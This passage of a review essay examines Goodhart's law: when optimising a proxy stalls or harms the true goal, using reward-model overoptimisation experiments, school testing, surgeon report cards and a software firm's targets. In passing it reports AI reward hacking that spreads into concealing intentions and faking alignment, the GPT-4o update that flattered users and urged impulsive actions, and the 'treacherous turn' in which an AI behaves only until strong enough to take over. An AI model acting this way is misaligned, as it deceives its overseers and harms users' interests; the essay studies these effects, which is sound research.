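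Samples of this size are too small to settle the question. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) argues that estimates of tail shape need a fixed series of checks, because each check catches a different kind of false alarm, even on textbook data. Sampling error also limits what a light-tailed result can show. The standard estimate of tail shape has an error of about 1 divided by the square root of the number of extreme values used, so the top 1 per cent of 16,000 samples (160 values) gives an error of 0.08. With this error, an exponential tail, which has a shape of 0, is hard to tell apart from a power law with a shape of 0.15, in which scores above a threshold become about 100 times rarer each time the threshold doubles.

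The effect of optimising a proxy also depends on the tail of the goal's distribution. Aouad and colleagues plotted the gold scores of all 8,192 answers for each of four prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. If that holds generally, very good answers are rarer than a bell curve would predict, leaving fewer for a proxy to select.

The light tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell, because light-tailed errors that are independent of the goal should not make it decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the goal, since text that produces a high error also tends to be bad. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

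Dependence can do the damage even with perfect bell curves. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score follow bell curves, and correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. With few candidates the higher average wins. With many, the wider spread wins, and the chance of picking a correct answer falls towards zero, which is worse than drawing an answer at random. The two maxima are level at roughly

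n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)),

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 1 apart and σ_c is 1. With σ_w at 1.5, n* is about 7. With σ_w at 1.2 it is about 270,000. A modest difference in spread thus decides whether anyone would ever notice the problem, and a plot of all the scores together can look perfectly light-tailed in both cases.

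### Answers that a program can check

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, measured the relationship between score and truth directly. Their goal is whether an answer is correct, which a program can verify. They rank the answers to each question by proxy score and record Q(u), the share that are correct at each rank u, where 0 is the lowest rank and 1 the highest. The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is then

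V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, taken over all ranks from 0 to 1.

As N grows, the weights concentrate on the highest scores. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the picks come from the top 1 per cent of scores. V can therefore decline only if Q falls somewhere among the highest scores, and a proxy that ranks answers well overall can still fail there.

In simulations with candidate pools of up to 512, the results matched the theory for independent errors, and whether the goal kept rising, levelled off or declined depended on the tail of the errors. The goal was still rising at 512 for one family of errors whose tail was technically heavy but thinned out very fast. When Gui and colleagues made the errors largest for the worst candidates, the goal's average fell below that of a random pick even with bell-curve errors.

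A language model then wrote 256 answers to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and did the same for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Four reward models scored every answer. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no accuracy curve showed a statistically supported decline. When they saw only the answer, one reward model, Tulu, failed on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and by 256 candidates it had fallen 6 percentage points from that peak (confidence interval 3 to 9 points). The 1 per cent of answers that Tulu scored highest were correct about 3 points less often than answers overall.

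The failure disappeared when the researchers put the conversation back into its usual form but masked the question, so missing information was not the cause. Tulu's curve peaked at 96 candidates and then fell by less than a point, well within the noise. This suggests that the unfamiliar layout caused the failure.

Gui and colleagues also analysed public data covering five tasks and many reward models, and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is the most encouraging result of these experiments, but the public pools held only 32 answers per question. Selecting the best of 32 amounts to 2.5 nats of optimisation, and a fault confined to the top 1 per cent of scores would hardly show until the pool reached about 100. Gui and colleagues warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the pool size.

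### Training on surface features

Selection from a fixed pool can only find answers that the model already sometimes writes, but training can make a rare behaviour universal. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no legal questions with a deliberately poor proxy. The reward was based on citations, legal jargon and length, not on whether the answer was right. They asked the model to end with a line stating yes or no, and tested it on 320 new questions before and after training.

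| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong | 40.0% | 3.7% |
| No readable answer | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Score with +1 for correct, −1 for wrong, 0 for no answer | +0.10 | +0.03 |

Accuracy fell far below its starting level, with no sign of an earlier rise. On a smaller test set, it was 50 per cent after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44 per cent after 30 and 33 per cent after 45. The signed score in the last row hardly changed, because the model had stopped giving wrong answers as well as right ones. Which of the two is the better measure of the goal depends on how bad it is to give no answer. A client may prefer no answer to a wrong one, but not a page of confident legal prose that never reaches an answer.

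Sahoo and Shenk also tracked the correlation between the proxy and the signed score over a sliding window of 128 answers. It stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, while accuracy collapsed. This looks like a weak effect under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlation-based definition. Because the proxy never correlated much with correctness, tracking the correlation did not help detect the collapse. The researchers had also designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it was no more useful. It depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, and after training it was near its maximum for almost every answer.

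The length limit may explain much of the collapse. The researchers capped each answer at 256 tokens, but the proxy kept rewarding length past that limit. By the second half of training the average answer was 250 tokens long, so the cap may have cut off the final line. Sahoo and Shenk say that testing the trained model with a larger limit would settle this, but they haven't done so. The model's legal reasoning may have survived. It got 66 per cent of the 35 questions it did answer right, against 56 per cent before training, but with so few answers the true figure could be from 49 to 79 per cent. The experiment used a single random seed and one set of reward weights, and the model started out barely better than chance. It therefore shows how completely a proxy that ignores the goal can be optimised, but little about the subtler proxies that developers use.

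### Harm to goals the reward did not measure

Optimisation can also harm goals that neither the proxy nor the test covers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit the rewards for coding tasks went on to misbehave in ways unrelated to the code. Experimenters who checked only whether the programs worked would have missed this, however often they checked.

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of spread as a general pattern. They suggest that a model trained on apparently harmless shortcuts learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and can apply that lesson elsewhere. The results they list include the model concealing its intentions and pretending to share its trainers' aims, and they add that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

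The mechanism differs from the one in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where an optimiser sacrifices whatever the proxy omits to free up resources. Honesty uses no resources that would help a model earn a coding reward. If the survey's account is right, the loss comes from what the model learns about evaluation in general, and even a careful comparison of the coding proxy with the coding goal would not show its size. To detect the loss, a developer has to test behaviour that the training did not target and compare the results with those from the same model before that training.

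## Observations: schools, hospitals and deployed AI systems

Outside the laboratory nobody can write down the true reward or train a gold model, so researchers who want to know what happened to the goal need a second measure that the people under pressure had little reason to raise. Researchers used a federal test for Kentucky's schools, and the records of patients who mostly never had the operation for heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania. The evidence on two recent AI cases is thinner. OpenAI had its staff's impressions of a chatbot, and researchers at a software firm had counts of code that engineers later withdrew.

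### Kentucky's state test

In the 1990s Kentucky schools could earn cash rewards, or face probation and a state takeover, based on their results on a new state test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics.

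RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, used outside tests to judge how much of the gain on Kentucky's KIRIS test was real learning. One was the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the federal government gives to samples of pupils and which has no consequences for their schools. Koretz later described the clearest discrepancy to Education Week (2008). Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose dramatically on KIRIS and fell slightly on NAEP, although the state had designed KIRIS to measure similar skills. He called the state gains "bogus".

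Koretz, Barron and colleagues surveyed teachers for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (1996). The teachers attributed the early gains far more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge. According to the Hoover Institution, Kentucky's average on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly.

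The best-known example of an apparent stall comes from Kentucky, where the proxy rose from 1992 to 1994 and the goal did not. But two scores two years apart can't show whether reading had been improving before, and the state's fourth-graders did better on NAEP in 1998 than in 1994. Critics suspected that Kentucky had raised its average by excluding more pupils with disabilities. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's own reading test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported.

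The newest reassessment, *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), covers the whole country. It pairs two-year changes in state test scores with changes in NAEP scores for the same state, grade and subject, wherever the state had kept its test unchanged.

| Period | Average change on state tests | Average change on NAEP |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | +0.094 | +0.038 |
| 2011–2013 | +0.043 | +0.045 |
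| 2015–2017 | +0.033 | −0.007 |
| 2017–2019 | +0.038 | −0.018 |
| 2022–2024 | +0.050 | −0.002 |

On average, state tests overstated progress on NAEP by about 0.05 standard deviations of pupils' scores every two years. Earlier studies had put the gap at 0.08, both for four states in the 1990s and for 26 states between 2003 and 2005.

Scores on both the state tests and NAEP fell sharply between 2019 and 2022, during the pandemic. In the other periods since 2015, state test scores rose while NAEP scores were flat or slightly down, which is what a weak Goodhart effect would look like. However, there is no group of states without high-stakes tests for comparison, and other influences may have held NAEP scores down. There is also no sign that pursuing higher state scores does harm. States whose own test scores rose faster also tended to do better on NAEP, with an estimated correlation of 0.61 between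 the true changes since 2015. But a state that gained 0.10 more than average on its own test would be expected to gain only about 0.02 more on NAEP.

Some of the gap may also reflect real learning, because each state's test follows its own curriculum and NAEP doesn't. According to a 2003 report from the testing research centre CRESST, comparing two tests is useful only when their trends differ very widely. Kentucky's early reading scores meet that condition more clearly than a gap of 0.05 does.

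### Surgeons' report cards in New York and Pennsylvania

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon who knows more about a patient than the state's statisticians do can still improve a published rate by turning away people who look likely to die.

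In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues therefore looked beyond the patients who had the operation. They used records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, to follow nearly everyone in it who entered hospital with a new heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons couldn't choose who was in this group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in all other states.

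| Patients | Outcome within a year | Change linked to the report cards, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Had bypass surgery | Death | About −1 |
| All with a heart attack | Return to hospital with heart failure | +0.5 |
| All with a heart attack | Death | +0.45, on the edge of statistical significance |
| Heart attack, not in hospital the year before | Return with heart failure | −0.2 |
| Heart attack, in hospital the year before | Return with heart failure | +2.1 |
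| Heart attack, in hospital the year before | Second heart attack | +0.4 |
| Heart attack, in hospital the year before | Death | +0.35 or +0.8, depending on the assumed starting date |

For comparison, about 9 per cent of all heart-attack patients returned with heart failure and about 33 per cent died within a year. The researchers write that heart failure rose by 2.3 points among the sicker patients, but that figure is the difference between the sicker and the healthier patients. Only the larger of the two estimates for deaths among sicker patients is statistically significant.

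The first row is the proxy, and earlier studies that looked only at bypass patients had taken such improvements as proof of better care. Dranove and colleagues found that the surgeons were operating on healthier people. Between 1990 and 1994, hospital spending on bypass patients in the year before surgery fell by 7 per cent in the two states and hardly changed elsewhere. Among heart-attack patients, it rose by 8 or 9 per cent both in the two states and elsewhere. In a survey the researchers cite, 63 per cent of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards. One benefit was that more of the severely ill patients were treated in teaching hospitals, which may give better care.

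The size of the harm is less convincing than its direction. Among the sicker patients, the share who had a bypass within a year barely changed, and the share who had an angioplasty, a less invasive way of opening the artery, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every missing operation had led to a return to hospital, that would not quite explain the 2.1-point rise in returns. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and other changes in medical practice, which they couldn't observe, explain the rest. The rise is still 1.5 points when only the neighbouring states of Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey are used as controls. But only two states adopted the policy, so the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that changed cardiac care there.

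This is the best-documented case here in which outcomes were worse than they would have been without the proxy, at least for sicker patients. A comparison with earlier years would not have shown the harm, because deaths within a year of a heart attack fell nationally from 40 per cent in 1987 to 33 per cent in 1994.

Dranove and colleagues had data for at most four years of the programmes and thought that the long-run effects might be positive. Chen and Meinecke reassessed the question in 2012 and also found both selection and better quality when the results were public, according to Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012), a blog post about their paper. They also pointed out that patients choose surgeons at the same time as surgeons choose patients, which makes the two hard to separate. Later figures from New York, reported by the medical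 news site MDedge, may be evidence of a long-run gain. After publication, 20 per cent of the surgeons in the worst-scoring quarter stopped doing bypass operations, compared with 5 per cent of the others. That helps patients if low scores meant low skill, but the scores are the proxy itself, and some of those who left may have been the surgeons who took the hardest cases.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

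On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Four days later it started withdrawing the update because of sycophancy, a tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning on a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

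Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and users who tried the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy, and it released the model based on the users' reactions.

The model then flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began fully restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had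 "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The proxy was users' approval, and the independent measure was the judgement of testers and staff, for which OpenAI published no numbers. OpenAI preferred the old version to the new one, so by its own account the new version did worse on the goal. The old version had also been trained on reward signals, so the comparison shows a decline from an earlier level but not how either version would compare with a model trained without feedback. The case also differs from the laboratory curves, in which researchers optimise one fixed proxy harder and harder, because OpenAI changed the mixture of signals as well as training on it further. It didn't publish a test of the thumbs signal alone.

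### A firm that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

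The target was met in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, and much of that rise came from AI tools. He et al. compared each developer before and after adopting the tools, and with colleagues in the same months, and estimated that the tools multiplied a developer's pull requests by about 1.5.

They also looked for signs that engineers were just inflating the count. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, whereas splitting work into smaller pieces would have shrunk it. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The timing is also evidence against gaming, since output hardly changed when the target was announced and rose as each developer adopted the tools.

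The researchers measured quality by the share of pull requests that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change. This share fell slightly. Developers also did not follow their AI-written changes with disproportionately many bug fixes in the next two weeks.

Reverts miss faults that engineers fix with a further change, faults that nobody has found yet, and code that works but will be expensive to maintain. They also don't measure whether customers wanted the new features. When output grows quickly, the share of changes reverted comes out too low, because reverts of last month's changes are divided by this month's larger total. The number of reverts per developer did rise by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests on the same estimate.

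Bug fixes rose by 2.6 times, which implies a rise from about 14 to 20 per cent of all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Part of the increase may come from labelling, since they sorted pull requests largely by title and AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

The clearest loss was in review, which the target left out.

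| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reverts become a weaker independent measure when people stop reading the code, because those people are less likely to find a reason to withdraw it. Human review also declined in the wider set of pull requests examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), where human comments per thousand changed lines fell by about half from early 2024, on both AI-written and other changes.

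The evidence from this firm fits any of the four curves, though it makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely during the months the records cover. In these data, a real doubling in the value of the software would look much the same as a stall, or as a slow decline in how well the engineers understand their own product. A stall would have been expensive, because spending on one of the AI tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

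### Limits of field evidence

These cases mostly offer only two levels of pressure, too few to reveal a peak in between. New York and Pennsylvania either published death rates or did not. Private report cards come closest to an intermediate level, since they give surgeons less reason to act. Healthcare Economist concluded that report cards affect both patient selection and quality only when the public can see them. If so, the benefit and the harm arrive together, and weaker pressure would not necessarily produce one without the other. States cannot test their hospitals at dozens of levels of pressure, as researchers can in a laboratory experiment.

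People also disagree about the goal. Kentucky's officials could reasonably argue that schools should teach what the state test covers. The report cards slightly helped about 70 per cent of heart-attack patients and considerably harmed the other 30 per cent, so the verdict on the cards depends on how one weighs the two groups. With GPT-4o, the people OpenAI wanted to serve had indicated that they liked the new model.

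Other things change at the same time as the pressure. Kentucky introduced its test as part of a broad reform of its schools. At the software firm, three new generations of AI models came out while the developers were learning to use the tools, and He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the new models from the effect of learning. Separating causes is harder over longer periods. In 2024 Kentucky's fourth-graders averaged 218 in reading, the same as in 1998, according to NAEP's *2024 Reading State Snapshot Report*, but after 26 years that result cannot be attributed to a testing policy of the 1990s.

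A stall is particularly hard to establish because a noisy measure can easily miss a real change. Reardon and colleagues estimate that the typical error in one state's two-year NAEP trend is about 0.046 standard deviations, almost as large as the average gap between the two kinds of test. A slight decline like Kentucky's could therefore hide a modest real gain, though not one as large as the steep rise on KIRIS.

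Published cases are not a random sample either. OpenAI published a detailed account because users had noticed the problem within days. If the update had only failed to make the model more useful, OpenAI would have had nothing to withdraw and probably nothing to explain, so dramatic failures are more likely to be published than stalls. Officials can also keep cases from being studied. Koretz told Education Week that few studies of inflated test scores exist because it is "politically rather hard" to ask a state for permission to do one. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, an essay that disputes the link between high stakes and inflated scores, objects that the case for the link rests on very few studies, one of them in an unnamed school district with unnamed tests. Because successes, stalls and failures are published at different and unknown rates, the number of published cases of each kind does not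 show how often each happens.

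## Which of the four Goodhart categories stall the goal and which make it worse

There are no reliable figures for how often optimising a proxy stalls the goal or harms it, but Garrabrant's four categories might help predict the outcome from the way the proxy is likely to fail. Garrabrant called the regressional kind by far the most benign. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, call the extremal kind "especially scary" because it tends to bring sharp changes with little or no warning. They add that as optimisation gets more powerful, the four kinds appear in roughly the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial.

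These remarks mostly describe when each kind of Goodhart effect appears and how easy it is to notice. They don't establish whether the goal stalls or gets worse, and every category allows more than one outcome.

### Regressional: selecting noise

In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the proxy is the goal plus bell-curve noise, and the selected candidates are better on average than the rest. Garrabrant therefore advises anyone who faces only this kind of failure to pick the option with the highest proxy value. This is good advice when the noise follows a bell curve, but with other independent errors the goal may level off or fall back to its starting level, though never below it. The top-scoring option may then be little better than a random pick.

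Demski and Garrabrant suggest replacing the raw score with a Bayes estimate, the best guess of the true value given the score and what is known about the errors. In their example, true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low. Someone who picks the highest of 100 raw scores gets the best of the 50 or so candidates whose scores are too high, and its true value averages about 2.2. Someone who knows how the errors work can tell that a score of 11 must be 1 plus 10, remove the error and pick the best of all 100, which averages 2.5.

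The same correction would remove the decline that heavy-tailed errors cause. If true values lie between 0 and 1 and most errors are tiny, a score of 5 is almost entirely luck. The best estimate of that applicant's true value is barely above average, so a school that ranked applicants by best estimates would prefer one who scored 0.99. The decline therefore comes from treating scores as true values. Avoiding it requires a good model of the errors, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the calculation is often infeasible and that the model may not include the truth among its possibilities.

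The guarantee against ending up below the starting point also disappears if the noise depends on the goal. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Candidates worth between −1 and 1 get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and everyone else gets an exact score. The errors average zero at every level of the goal, and none of them is heavy-tailed. If the same noise were independent of the goal, the average goal would rise without limit.

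Kwa and colleagues state that in this example the average goal returns to 0 as the cutoff rises. Working through the example gives a limit of 1 instead, because among the candidates with noisy scores, those worth nearly 1 need the least luck to pass the cutoff. The average goal climbs to 0.74 for about the top third of scorers, drops to 0.32 for about the top 2 per cent, and then recovers very slowly. Their conclusion that dependence can stop the goal from growing still holds. With a small change to the example, so that the noisy scores belong to candidates worth between −2 and −1, the average goal of the top scorers tends to −1, well below where it started. Both versions are still regressional, because Manheim and Garrabrant define that kind as selection for noise.

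In the comments on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, one reader worried that a developer would treat the result for independent errors as proof that the worst case does no harm. The reply was that Kwa and Thomas assumed independence because they had set out to model regressional Goodhart, and that extremal Goodhart is probably more important overall.

### Extremal: an unfamiliar range

Garrabrant's example is sugar. Humans evolved to like it because, when it was scarce, eating it was correlated with nutrition and survival. Then they became good at obtaining it, ate far too much and became less healthy. A reader objected that sugar had only been a proxy for calories, not vitamins, and that people had kept an open-ended taste for something that stops being good for them beyond some amount. Garrabrant answered that this was the point, since people had learned the preference when sugar was scarce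 and their own optimisation took them out of those conditions.

One such curve can produce every outcome. Suppose, using invented numbers, that s portions of sugar change a person's health by s − s²/20. Someone who has only seen people eat up to two portions would see an almost straight line. Health stalls at around 10 portions, where the gain is 5, then declines, returning to its starting level at 20 portions. Beyond that, the person would be healthier without any sugar. Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, meaning that the relationship holds throughout, but people learned a simplified version of it from a narrow range.

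They distinguish it from a change in regime, where a different relationship takes over beyond some threshold. In their simple model, the goal equals the proxy plus a constant x up to the threshold, and the proxy plus a constant y above it. If y is smaller than x, the goal drops by the difference when the proxy crosses the threshold, then rises one-for-one with the proxy again. The goal ends below where it started only if the drop is larger than its total rise before and after the threshold.

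Garrabrant also describes a purely geometrical case. The proxy and the goal are correlated bell curves, but only combinations inside a circle are possible. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the circle has a radius of 4 standard deviations. The average goal is about 2.1 where the proxy is 2.9. Near the edge of the circle, a higher proxy value leaves less room for the goal, so the average falls to 1.7 at a proxy value of 3.5 and to 1.1 at 3.8. At the very edge the goal is 0, its starting level. The overall correlation doesn't reveal this decline, because hardly any ordinary samples come near the edge.

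The evidence on sudden falls is mixed. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's agents lost true reward abruptly once they passed a capability threshold, as Demski and Garrabrant would expect. But Gao and colleagues found that gold scores fell smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe them, and they attribute the fall mainly to extremal effects. If they are right, an extremal failure can also be gradual enough for someone who measures the goal to stop in time.

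Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilisation, a remedy for people who can't measure the goal. It needs a set of options whose scores, on average, overstate the goal by no more than a known amount c. The system picks at random from the top fraction f, and the average overestimate can then be at most c/f. If ordinary plans are overrated by 0.01 points on average, a random pick from the top 1 per cent is overrated by at most 1 point on average. This limits how much worse the result can be than its score, but it guarantees a gain only if the score exceeds the starting level by more than that limit. They warn that choosing a smaller fraction will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

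### Causal: pushing something that doesn't lead to the goal

Demski and Garrabrant's example of a causal failure is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. Umbrellas and rain are correlated, but carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather. By default, therefore, a causal failure stalls the goal from the start, and the proxy rises while the goal stays the same.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate three ways of intervening, and in one of them the goal does improve for a while:

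- A teacher changes the marks in the register. The pupils know exactly what they knew before.
- Someone acts on a link between the goal and the proxy. If knowledge makes pupils confident and confidence raises their marks in an oral exam, coaching them to sound confident raises the marks without adding knowledge.
- Someone acts on a shared cause of both. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises scores on two different tests. Once the pupils have mastered those skills, the remaining differences on one test have less to do with the other, and a further push on the first test may do nothing for the second.

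Manheim and Garrabrant stress that acting on a shared cause need not give a worse overall result than not optimising, although an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

A causal failure does harm when the action taken to raise the proxy has harmful side effects. Garrabrant's tentative example is a person who avoids the doctor because people who hear no bad news about their health tend to be healthy. Not hearing the news has no effect on an illness, but missing treatment does. One reader of Garrabrant's post imagined an early basketball team that puts its players in high-heeled shoes because tall players do better. The shoes slow the players down and injure their feet, so the team plays worse than before. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a plan to build windmills where the wind is strong. Enough windmills in one area will slow the wind, and each new one may then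 take power from its neighbours.

A small drawback can turn a stall into harm, as happens with the length of a chatbot's answers. Gao and colleagues suppose that informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model learns to favour length. Training then produces longer answers that are no better. This would be a stall if readers didn't mind the extra length, but they do. Gao and colleagues report that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. The harm was probably greater for the legal model that Sahoo and Shenk trained, since padding seems to have used up the space it needed for its final yes or no.

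Gao and colleagues also use length as an example of the extremal kind. In that version, longer answers are better within the range covered by the reward model's training data, and stop being better beyond it. In both versions the goal stalls, then declines if extra length makes answers worse, but in the extremal version it improves first.

### Adversarial: other people's aims

Manipulation may change only the measurement. Readers of Garrabrant's post gave the example of a college basketball player who grows his hair up so that scouts will measure him as taller. If every player adds about the same height this way, the scouts' ranking hardly changes and only some effort is wasted. If only a few do, the scouts' choices get a little worse but are probably still better than choosing at random. Kentucky's early reading gains seem to be a similar case.

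In other cases, manipulators raise the proxy by acting against the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story, which they treat as possibly legendary, in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras for the reward, and the scheme ended with more cobras than before. New York's report cards similarly gave heart surgeons a reason to turn away very ill patients. In such cases, the goal ends up worse than it started because the easiest way to raise the measure harms the people or things it was supposed to help.

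Manheim and Garrabrant also model an agent who can't change the measure but can influence which options the regulator sees. Suppose a minister always chooses the plan with the highest forecast growth, and an adviser knows this. The adviser shortlists only plans that have inflated forecasts and suit a friend's business. The minister then picks the one with the highest forecast, which also serves the friend. If the friend's interests have nothing to do with growth, the minister gets less growth than forecast but may still do better than with a random plan. If the friend profits from something that holds growth back, the result is worse than a random plan.

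Garrabrant argues that an agent's goal and the optimiser's goal are "naturally opposed" because both depend on common resources. This is too general, since the degree of opposition varies. A young player who exaggerates his height to get a contract also wants to play well, so his goal mostly agrees with the team's. Garrabrant puts the "treacherous turn" at the other extreme, where an AI system does what people want only while it is too weak to take over. The proxy there is good behaviour during training, and the loss could be the largest possible.

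Demski and Garrabrant consider the adversarial kind even harder to see at low levels of optimisation than the extremal kind, so they put it last in their order of appearance. Adversaries have a reason to wait until testing is over, and those that arise from a system's own search for solutions won't appear until the search is powerful enough. This order fits a single machine that people make steadily more powerful better than it fits institutions, where people can start to manipulate a measure as soon as it affects them. Surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were operating on healthier patients within four years of the first report cards.

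### Dividing a measured curve among the categories

Gao and colleagues tried to match the categories to the two coefficients of their fitted curves, α for the early gain and β for the later fall. They begin with a model of regressional Goodhart in which gold scores are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent noise that is either normal or very small. In that model, the gold score always rises with the proxy score. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the noise did not fit those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

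"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses α to estimate the regressional effect. The proxy score grew roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence, so the paper interprets the difference between the proxy's slope and α as the loss from selecting noise. If the proxy gained 1 point per unit of d and α were 0.7, the loss would be 0.3 points per unit. The paper attributes β mostly to extremal effects. As training moves the language model away from the kind of answers the reward model learned from, the link between the proxy and gold scores weakens. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which the paper interprets as greater robustness. It expects causal effects to behave like regressional ones in its data, presumably because a useless feature such as length adds to the proxy score and nothing to the gold score.

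They left out adversarial effects because they did not think their models, from 2022 and earlier, were powerful enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warned that their formulas may break down once models can do this. Wang, Tian and colleagues have since listed models that concealed their intentions during training, so the reason for leaving out these effects does not apply to current systems.

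Under this interpretation, retraining the reward model on the language model's latest answers should reduce extremal effects but not regressional ones, because in their calculation the gain from extra rounds comes entirely through β. This is plausible, since fresh comparisons make unfamiliar answers familiar to the reward model, whereas noise is present even among familiar answers. But the calculation assumes that α stays the same from round to round.

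Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining over four rounds, each of which added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 70 million. After one round, the gold score became negative at a KL divergence of about 200 nats. If zero marks the unoptimised model's score, as it does in Gao and colleagues' curves, the policy had become worse than the model it started from. After four rounds, with each new policy starting from the original model, the score stayed positive even at high divergence.

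The collapse at high divergence disappeared even for reward models that learned only from the latest round's comparisons, which supports the extremal interpretation. These models had no more data than in the first round, but the data came from a more optimised model. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from all rounds, which probably also reduces noise, so the experiment can't show whether the regressional part stays the same. Improvements levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

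Starting each round from the previous round's model, as Gao and colleagues' calculation assumes, worked badly. In the worst combination, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. The calculation gives its best result when each round stops at its peak, and these rounds ran past theirs, so they do not quite refute the calculation. But the failure does show that a model can be hard to repair after training has gone too far.

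### Doubts about the division

When Gao and colleagues presented their results on a forum, a reader doubted that Goodhart effects would separate neatly into the terms of a formula. They replied that they could cleanly separate at least the regressional effects that meet their assumptions about noise, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry". Their estimate of the regressional part relies on the slope of the proxy scores, but their paper reports that a straight line did not fit those scores well.

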